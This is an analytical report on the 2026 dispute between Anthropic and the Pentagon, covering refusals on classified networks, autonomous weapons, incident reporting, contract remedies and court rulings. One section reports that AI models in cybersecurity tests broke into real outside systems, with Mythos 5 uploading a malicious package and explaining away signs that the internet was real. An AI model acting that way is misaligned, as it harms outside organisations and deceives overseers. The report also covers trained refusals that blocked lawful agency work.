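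### "No riskier" than the others

The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other developers' models. This matters because the argument about new versions applies to every developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models out of the Pentagon's sight, and their weights are no easier to interpret. The California court noted that many suppliers of ordinary military software could also slip something unwanted into an update. If opacity and control over training were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon would have almost no suppliers left.

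The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted to protect the integrity of its models, given its conduct in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon. A buyer can reasonably consider trust. When two products are equally hard to inspect, the seller's intentions matter more, and a general might well prefer a supplier that had not publicly objected to part of the work.

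The evidence about Anthropic's intentions was thin. Anthropic argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted the model. That is a good answer to the charge of secret sabotage, but a weaker one to the risk the D.C. Circuit described, which requires neither secrecy nor malice. A company can openly train its values into a model in good faith and still deliver one that refuses a lawful order.

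OpenAI says it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training, so its training choices also shape how its models respond to military requests. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT therefore leaves the Pentagon just as exposed to a developer's training choices. Using models from several developers reduces that exposure, because the models are unlikely to share the same hidden fault.

### Refusals that come with the weights

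Safety training is also the only restriction built into the model's weights. The operator of a closed network can reconfigure or remove a filter, but every copy of the model comes with its trained tendency to refuse certain requests.

The commercial version of Claude may refuse to work with classified material. This makes sense on the public internet, where a document marked "secret" may well be a leak. On a secret network, almost every document has such a marking, so the same caution would make the model useless. Anthropic therefore trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better.

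In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shows what happens when an agency has the wrong version. During the contract talks, Amodei emailed Michael that the problem was "almost resolved". The government's lawyers raised the incident repeatedly in court, but nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

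The court's account does not specify whether those refusals came from Claude's training or from a filter on the commercial service. The difference hardly matters for an agency with an internet connection, since the host can adjust a filter or switch the agency to another model. On an air-gapped network, where it matters a great deal, the commercial filters would be absent and Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, so any refusal by Claude Gov must come from its training or from something the integrator has added.

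If a model on a closed network refuses a request because of its training, an analyst can reword the request, and the integrator can add instructions explaining that the users are authorised. If neither works, they have to wait for a new version, unless someone with access to the weights retrains the model to refuse less, as people have done cheaply with open-weight models. It is not public whether the Pentagon's contractors have the access or the right to retrain Claude this way.

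Trained-in refusals have weaknesses as a way of enforcing red lines. A model cannot reliably refuse mass surveillance if it cannot tell it from a search for earthquake survivors. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not enforce its military usage policy by technical means, so it apparently did not expect training to be enough.

The other problem is acceptance testing, which protects the Pentagon from sabotage but also shows it which requests a model refuses. The Pentagon can then insist on a more compliant version or buy from another supplier. A refusal that would seriously hinder military work is therefore unlikely to reach a classified network unless the military agrees to it or the testers miss it. If the testers miss it, an officer might first discover it in the middle of an operation, which is close to what Michael feared.

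### Does keeping a model in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons", because these would need a model running on an "edge device", such as the computer inside a drone.

This makes some engineering sense. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and a data centre, so a drone that must keep searching for targets after it loses contact needs to carry its own software. Even when the link works, a signal takes about half a second to travel to a ground station and back through a geostationary satellite, and a large model may need several more seconds to answer. That is too slow for a weapon that has to hit an incoming missile.

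Many attacks are slower than that. A model in a data centre could pick out a parked lorry in surveillance images and send its coordinates to a drone, and a much simpler program on board could fly the drone there. Jamming the link after launch would not stop the attack, because the drone would already have the coordinates. If no person reviewed the choice of target, this would be a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition, even though OpenAI's model would never have left the cloud.

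Maven, which reportedly ranked targets in Iran with the help of a cloud-based Claude, already does something like the first half of this. Whether a person then checks the list depends on the military's procedures and on how the integrator connects its software. Moving the model onto or off the drone changes neither. A cloud model could also write code for a weapon's on-board program or help train a smaller model for the weapon, so its output could be used on the battlefield even if its weights stayed in the cloud.

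OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" is therefore too strong. Its red line against directing autonomous weapons would, on a natural reading, cover the drone and the lorry, but the cloud-only rule does not enforce that part. OpenAI has to depend instead on its safety stack, its cleared staff and a contract clause that applies only where law or policy already requires human control.

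The cloud-only rule still has some value because it excludes weapons that need a large model on board while they are out of contact, and it keeps copies of the weights out of equipment that an enemy might capture. It also means that every request passes through a data centre, where a filter could block it or an operator could cut off the weapon's access. Nobody could do this if a thousand drones each carried a copy of the model. In an air-gapped cloud, however, the person able to cut off access would normally work for the operator or the agency. OpenAI has not said whether its cleared engineers could cut off access without the Pentagon's permission.

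## What happens when something goes wrong?

When an incident occurs, someone has to detect it, report it to people who can act, diagnose the cause, contain the damage and correct the problem. On a commercial cloud, the developer and the cloud operator can usually do most of this between them. On a classified network, the agency and its contractors control almost every step, and the developer may never learn about the incident.

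How much this matters depends on the kind of incident. In a forbidden use, the customer uses the model for something the developer's terms ban, such as mass surveillance, and the model may work perfectly. In a harmful error, the model makes a mistake during permitted work, such as attributing an intercepted call to the wrong person. In a security breach, someone gains unauthorised access to data, systems or the model's weights. An agency has good reason to investigate errors and breaches, because they harm it, but much less reason to investigate a forbidden use that its own leaders ordered.

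| Step | Commercial cloud | Classified cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The host's classifiers and reviewers, the customer, or outsiders such as journalists | Users, agency auditors, and cleared staff of the operator or integrator |
| Report | Anyone can contact the developer or operator | Staff use secure channels inside the government; telling the developer may need permission |
| Diagnose | Whoever holds the logs, with the developer's help if the model is at fault | The agency or integrator, from its own logs; the developer only if they share them |
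| Contain | The host blocks requests or suspends the account | The operator, integrator or agency disconnects the model or the user |
| Correct | The host changes the filters or model; the customer changes its procedures | The integrator changes instructions and filters; the developer can train a new version, which the agency tests |

A model's error is in one respect easier to investigate on a classified network than on a commercial service, where the host may have replaced the model since the error occurred. The weights on the classified network do not change, so if someone kept the prompt and documents, the agency can run them through the same model a hundred times and count how often the error recurs.

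Correcting the error is harder. If better instructions don't help, the developer has to train a new version, and it needs examples of the failure to train on. The real examples may be secret. The agency could write an unclassified imitation with invented names and places, but it would have to guess which features of the original caused the mistake. The developer's cleared employees could also study the original inside the network, if the agency let them. (Anthropic had it easier with the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model.)

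### The Venezuela operation

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. Two sources with knowledge of the situation said the military used Claude during the operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Claude's exact role is not public. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Claude was available through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software, and had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. Albergotti thought it played no meaningful part in the capture.

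Anthropic could not have learned this from its own systems, because it saw neither the prompts nor the risk scores, but it may have followed the news. Within hours, President Trump had announced the raid and credited "a certain expertise that we have" with turning off the lights in Caracas. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described more than 150 aircraft working in close coordination. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that these statements gave anyone at Anthropic good reason to ask whether and how the company's technology had been involved.

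By most accounts, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's use in the raid. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used. The official said the question implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". In Albergotti's account, the subject came up at a regular check-in between the companies. The Palantir executive thought the Anthropic official disapproved and, according to a senior Defense Department official, reported the conversation to the Pentagon. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays a more neutral version from the Wall Street Journal, in which someone from Anthropic asked a contact at Palantir afterwards how the military had used Claude.

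Anthropic's spokesperson called the account of the exchange false. The company said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

That exception leaves room for a technical conversation in which the raid came up. If there was one, the two sides may be describing the same exchange and disagreeing about its tone, which no public document records. A nervous listener could easily confuse an ordinary customer support question about how Claude had performed with a question about whether it should have been used in the raid at all.

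The court evidence does not establish what the Anthropic executive meant. Under Secretary Emil Michael swore that the executive had questioned the propriety of Claude's use, in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for supporting operations. The California court found nothing in the record to show whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, about morality or law, or about something else. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic suggested to the federal appeals court in Washington that there had been a misunderstanding. The California court's account of the comment names neither the operation nor the supplier, but news reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court linked the exchange to Palantir and the Venezuela raid.

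There was probably no forbidden use to investigate. Capturing a foreign leader is not mass surveillance of Americans, and none of these accounts describes Claude choosing and attacking targets by itself. Michael himself described the use in his memorandum as "clearly permitted" under the terms Anthropic had agreed with the Pentagon's prime contractor. Before the designation, Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government does not dispute this.

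The D.C. Circuit's majority described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an ongoing overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which the government itself treated the use as permitted. According to press accounts, the inquiry also came after the raid. Perhaps the judges meant only that someone had asked whether the bans applied, and that the Pentagon could not be confident of the answer in a future operation.

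*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael wondering on a podcast what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". He took the matter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were on one supplier. His worry was reasonable even without a kill switch, since a model can refuse a request by itself. The Pentagon also had reason to dislike a supplier asking a contractor about a secret operation, since an honest answer might have disclosed classified information.

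A developer that cannot see any logs has to start by asking someone what happened, and Anthropic could ask only its partner and its customer. The Pentagon later cited the questioning as one of its reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Other developers would presumably now hesitate to ask Palantir what their models had done, and Palantir would hesitate to answer. The parties could have reduced the risk by naming cleared contacts in advance and agreeing on what the developer was entitled to ask.

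### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In a case that began the previous summer, Microsoft had far more control because it operated the cloud itself, but it still learned of the alleged misuse from a newspaper.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone call recordings obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. GeekWire identifies the unit as Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence organisation. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

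In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had already carried out one review, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents with help from an outside firm, and had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. But it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The Guardian's allegations were more precise and concerned Azure. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

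The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not access customer content in this type of investigation, for privacy reasons (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Those records supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

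Business records like these can make a source's account more believable, for example when a journalist's contact describes an enormous archive in a Dutch data centre and the bills show enormous amounts of Dutch storage. They cannot show that the files contain phone calls, or whose calls they are. So Smith did not claim to have proved the whole story, and acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not reach.

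On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying its cybersecurity services to Israel. Because Microsoft ran the services, it could withdraw some without ending the relationship.

Microsoft's cut-off may have come too late to affect the data. GeekWire cites a Guardian report that the unit had moved its files in early August and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered The Guardian's request for comment. If the report is right, Microsoft's withdrawal did not stop the surveillance, and a customer with several suppliers can keep working when one withdraws.

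A developer would find it hard to repeat even this on an American classified network, because a source who described a secret archive to a newspaper would risk prosecution. Business records might still help, because a developer paid by volume would notice if use of its model tripled in a month, though it would not know why. It is not public whether any developer receives usage totals from these networks.

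### When the developer holds the transcripts

Anthropic had a much fuller record when its own models broke into outside companies during cybersecurity tests. These incidents were model errors for Anthropic and security breaches for the companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

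On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It identified three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

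Anthropic moved quickly once it looked at the transcripts, but it had held them since April. Its search also missed a batch of them. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. Keeping the records let Anthropic find the incidents later, but it did not detect them when they happened.

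Anthropic also used the records to correct its diagnosis. In July it had mainly blamed the test set-up, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and by pursuing the task recklessly.

The most serious evidence concerned Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Researchers edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from various points in the transcript. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that in July it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had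 written about their own beliefs.

The right fix depends on whether the problem was the test set-up or the model. Closing an open network connection would correct a bad set-up, but a reckless model could cause trouble elsewhere and needs different training. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training probably explain part of the improvement.

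All this is Anthropic's own account, although its second report was less flattering to the company than the first, which makes the account somewhat more credible. METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

On a classified network, the material needed for such an analysis would be split between the developer and the agency or integrator. The agency or integrator might hold the transcript and could rerun the deployed copy. The developer has the training history and the best tools for examining the model's internals. Unless they cooperate, the agency might establish that the model made a mistake without learning why, and the developer would have nothing to examine.

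A government can share this sort of information when secrecy does not prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic plans to assess the test transcripts as well.

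### Who has to report what

Reporting laws do little to get information to a developer. Most cybersecurity rules require suppliers to report to the government, and the new American AI safety laws require the developer itself to report.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports, and how soon | Classified or national security use | Duty to tell the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal cloud rules | Threats to data or systems, and violations of security rules | The cloud operator tells affected agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency, generally within an hour | A separate government channel applies | None |
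| Pentagon contract rules | Cyber incidents affecting protected data, systems or cloud services | The contractor tells the Pentagon, generally within 72 hours | Covered; cleared contractors must report incidents on classified systems immediately | None |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, certain deaths or injuries, and some deception by a model | The developer tells the state's emergency office within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk"; gives way to conflicting federal contracts | None |
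| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | The developer tells a new state office within 72 hours | Probably similar to California | None |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths or breaches of fundamental rights | The system's provider tells national authorities, usually within 15 days; developers of the most capable models tell the EU's AI Office | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Users of high-risk systems must tell the provider, which may not be the model's developer |

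American cybersecurity rules are mainly about intrusions. The federal definition of an incident also includes violations of "acceptable use policies", but this ordinarily means an agency's own rules for its computers, not a developer's terms. An authorised analyst who uses a model for mass surveillance has not broken into anything, and a model that misidentifies a building has not necessarily compromised any data. If someone stole the weights from a classified cloud, the operator would have to tell the government, but the developer would be guaranteed notice only if its own contract required it.

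Other Pentagon rules do cover unlawful conduct. Staff must report suspected violations of the law of war through the chain of command, and "questionable intelligence activities", which include unlawful surveillance of Americans, to oversight officials. These duties apply to secret work and to any tool the staff used, so they may be the most useful reporting rules for misuse of a model. But they do not require anyone to tell the developer, or cover lawful uses that the developer prohibits. For example, if an agency may legally buy Americans' location records, these rules do not require an analyst to report using a model to sort them.

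SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies directly to developers, but its thresholds are high. To count as catastrophic, harm generally has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also come about in one of several listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a crime-like act by a model without meaningful human oversight. The law also covers smaller harms in a few cases, such as when developers lose control of a model and someone is injured. Anthropic's break-ins probably fell outside the law, since nobody was reported hurt, no one stole the weights, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

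Suppose a model on a classified network ranked the wrong building as a target, an officer approved it, and 60 civilians died. An honest mistake in war can be lawful, in which case the federal exclusion would probably apply. The officer's approval might also take the strike outside the listed routes to catastrophe. Even if the incident still had to be reported, the 15 days would begin only when the developer discovered it, and nobody on the network would have to tell the developer. New York's shorter deadline would not help if the developer never found out.

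Of the laws and policies in the table, only the EU's law requires users to send information back towards the maker of a system. An organisation using a high-risk AI system, a legal category that includes many uses in policing and border control, must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the authorities. The provider is normally the company that markets the finished system, such as an integrator, so the developer of the underlying model might hear about the incident only if that company passes the news on. Police forces may withhold sensitive operational data, and exclusively military systems are exempt. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

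A developer that wants to be told about incidents on a classified network therefore has to negotiate for it. The extracts OpenAI has published from its Pentagon agreement contain no promise to notify the company of a breach, though the redacted oversight terms might. A short notice that a user had broken a particular clause, and that the agency had removed the user's access, might reveal little enough to be allowed off the network. The agency would still have to decide that there had been a breach, which is unlikely if its own leadership had approved the use.

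## Who can enforce a restriction against the US government?

Anthropic sued the government twice in 2026 over its response to the company's restrictions, but neither lawsuit accused the Pentagon of breaking them. If an agency broke a developer's terms on a classified network, the developer could do little except stop supplying new models, and the companies that run the cloud and the software would have strong reasons not to get involved. The government's own lawyers, auditors and overseers could do more, but their job is to enforce the government's rules rather than a company's.

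### What a developer can do about a breach

A contract normally binds only the parties that agreed to it. The Pentagon's platform partners had accepted Anthropic's military usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic's most obvious claim would therefore have been against the platform partner.

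The restriction would also bind the Pentagon if the partner had copied it into its contract with the department. Even then, usually only the partner could sue, because a subcontractor generally cannot sue the government over a contract it did not sign. Anthropic would have had to persuade a company like Palantir to sue the Pentagon, one of Palantir's largest customers.

OpenAI has a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but its remedies would still be weak. The federal court that hears most large contract claims against the government can award money but generally cannot order an agency to stop doing something. OpenAI's loss would also be hard to measure in money if an agency had paid for the model in full but used it on people the agreement excludes.

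A developer's main remedy is therefore to terminate the contract. Ordinary procurement contracts make this difficult because their standard clauses require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. The General Services Administration's usual terms for commercial licences go further by barring a supplier from suspending a licence unilaterally, even if it thinks the agency has broken it. The supplier has to bring a claim while continuing to perform. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to developers were prototype agreements, which fall outside most of these rules, so a developer may have negotiated terms that make termination easier. But ending a contract does not switch off a copy of the model on an air-gapped network, and the Pentagon now has other suppliers.

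A developer that terminates for breach may also have to prove the breach. Suppose a journalist tells OpenAI that a military unit has used ChatGPT to track the organisers of a protest. OpenAI would need to show that the unit used ChatGPT and not Grok, which may be available on the same system. It would also need to show that the organisers were Americans, and that the tracking was intentional, because the amended contract covers only intentional surveillance. The prompts might prove all of this, but by default they belong to the Pentagon, and on a classified network they are probably secret.

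In court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent a court from hearing a contractor's plausible defence, the court should leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. By that logic, a court might take no action against a developer that had already withdrawn from its contract, but it would not order the government to stop a secret programme at a developer's request.

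A developer can refuse to renew a contract without having to prove anything. This is probably the remedy a developer would use in practice, and its effect depends on how much the customer wants the next model.

### What the cloud operator and integrator can do

On a classified network, the operator and the integrator are the only private companies that could stop a forbidden use while it was happening. An integrator can disconnect a model from a tool or restrict which staff may call it. An operator can suspend a service, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry. Both companies may know more than the developer about what the agency is doing, although some programmes will be closed to them too.

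Contractors have less reason to enforce a restriction than the developer does. The same standard clauses oblige them to keep performing during a dispute, and their staff cannot tell a developer about classified work without permission. They may also have made incompatible promises. A contractor that has promised the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its product and accepted a developer's ban on mass surveillance will break one of those promises if the Pentagon orders lawful mass surveillance. I expect it would side with the Pentagon, which pays it.

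The events of 2026 made contractors less likely to confront the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm after the government's measures, according to undisputed evidence in the California case. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the appeals court's September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

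If an operator or integrator ignores a breach, the developer could sue it or refuse to supply it with the next model. Large cloud companies can also afford to lose one contract. But the US government is a far bigger customer than Israel's defence ministry, and it can investigate, regulate and exclude American companies.

### The pressure on Anthropic

Besides the supply chain designation, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence.

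The government did not carry out that threat, so no court has decided whether it could have used the act this way. Moving a military order to the front of a factory's queue is a familiar use of the act, but its power to make a company sell on terms it rejects is more doubtful. The act's regulations generally allow a supplier to refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would not have needed to make Anthropic change the copies of Claude already in use, because only the contract stopped the Pentagon from using them for surveillance. An order to train a new version would have led to a harder legal fight.

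The California court thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the same company could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. That reasoning is a little hasty, because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and its unreliability matters more as a military comes to depend on it. But a government that believed this would quietly try to secure the supply or find a replacement, and the measures that followed were very public.

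President Donald Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Anthropic's deadline expired. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

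Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made Amazon choose between selling cloud services to the Pentagon and selling them to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for it. They argued that he could not have meant it, although he had not withdrawn it when the court ruled six months later. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

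The formal designations were narrower. Hegseth used two laws, and much of the later disagreement between the courts comes from their wording.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks, according to Lawfare, a legal analysis site. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. A designation does not let him ban unrelated business with the supplier. Just Security, another legal site, called the law a tailored authority for protecting the most sensitive military systems and warned against using it to settle an ideological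 dispute over contract terms.

The other law, section 4713 of title 41, dates from 2018. Agency heads in general can use it, and it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. The agency normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can postpone both if there is an urgent national security need. Hegseth used this urgent procedure. According to Anthropic's appeal brief, the company received a notice on 4 March but did not get the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

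### Two laws, two rulings

Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to section 4713 exclusions. Anthropic therefore sued there over its designation under that section and brought its other claims in California.

| | California court (Judge Rita Lin), 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | The orders of 27 February and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
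| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No. The law is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly | Yes. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and they had blocked government requests |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
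| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Outcome | Designation struck down; agencies barred from carrying out the February orders | Exclusion upheld |

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards in section 3252. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the regulations had not been updated to reflect the change.

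The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. One refers to an "adversary", and it is a stretch to call an American company that because it bargains hard. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which plainly includes a company. The difficult word in that section is "manipulate", which the D.C. Circuit's majority applied to the way Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks.

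Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. The sentence structure supports him, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The majority's reading could also cover every other developer that trains its model to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, similarly warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

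In the majority's defence, Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in section 3252. A military whose software won't perform lawful tasks has a real problem, whatever the supplier's motives. The definition fits trained-in refusals best and usage policies worst, because a usage policy cannot change how the software runs.

The two courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because Michael's memorandum was central to both cases. Lin relied on the government's language. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also noted that nobody had raised a supply chain concern in the two years the restrictions had been in place. The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon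 acted only after the company refused its terms. The D.C. Circuit accepted essentially that explanation.

Both findings may be partly right, because the courts reviewed different measures and the D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower one. The failed negotiation is a good explanation for removing Claude from Pentagon systems, but a poor one for ordering the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude or forbidding military suppliers to do any business with Anthropic.

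On due process, the courts differed over urgency. Lin thought a hearing beforehand would have burdened the Pentagon little and might have cleared up its misunderstanding about remote access to Claude. The D.C. Circuit had already given the war more weight in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. It contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, as Krumins and Ligon recount. Anthropic was able to contest the exclusion afterwards, and received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration in early June, about three months after the exclusion took effect.

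### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling, though accounts of the case are less clear about why. Krumins and Ligon say she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would support the majority, so their summary is probably missing the word "not". Whitford (2026) reports that she called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, which is consistent with that correction.

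The vote did not simply follow party lines. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, are Trump appointees and that President Joe Biden appointed Lin. But President George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

### How both rulings can stand

The courts ruled on different orders under different laws, so an agency can comply with both rulings. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems and contractors' work on those systems. It may not enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's wider boycott, and the agencies covered by Lin's ruling may not carry out the president's ban. A company that builds software for the Army might therefore have to remove Claude from that software but could still use it to write marketing material.

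Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she left other agencies free to end their contracts by lawful means. Anthropic never argued otherwise. Lawfare also wrote that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

Neither court enforced the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Lin's ruling protects a developer from being punished for criticising the government in public. That matters to a developer deciding whether to hold out for a restriction, but it gives the developer no say over how an agency uses a model it already has.

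The D.C. Circuit's ruling will probably matter more than Lin's in the next dispute. Lin's decision does not bind other courts. Section 4713 cases can go only to the D.C. Circuit, which has just read the law broadly, so an agency head who wanted to exclude a stubborn supplier would have little reason to use section 3252 instead.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The court had still not decided the petition in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s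 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That record is a reason to take the petition seriously, but three cases are not many, and the court grants very few such requests.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin issued her August decision. That decision granted permanent relief, which replaced the March injunction and made it largely irrelevant. To undo the permanent relief, the government would have to appeal the new judgment. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, the Supreme Court would have more reason to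 step in.

### Enforcement from inside the government

Under an any-lawful-use clause, the government agrees only to obey the law, which it must do anyway. The internal overseers who enforce the law therefore also enforce almost all of the contract.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate" human judgement, which could allow a person to approve a mission rather than each shot. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior-level review of new weapons for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. Officers take such directives seriously, and a military lawyer who objects can delay a weapon for months.

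But the directive is the department's own policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. An outsider would also find it very hard to enforce in court. Anthropic could rely on the Pentagon's procurement regulations before Lin because the Pentagon had used them against the company. Nobody would have a similar opportunity if the military quietly skipped a weapons review.

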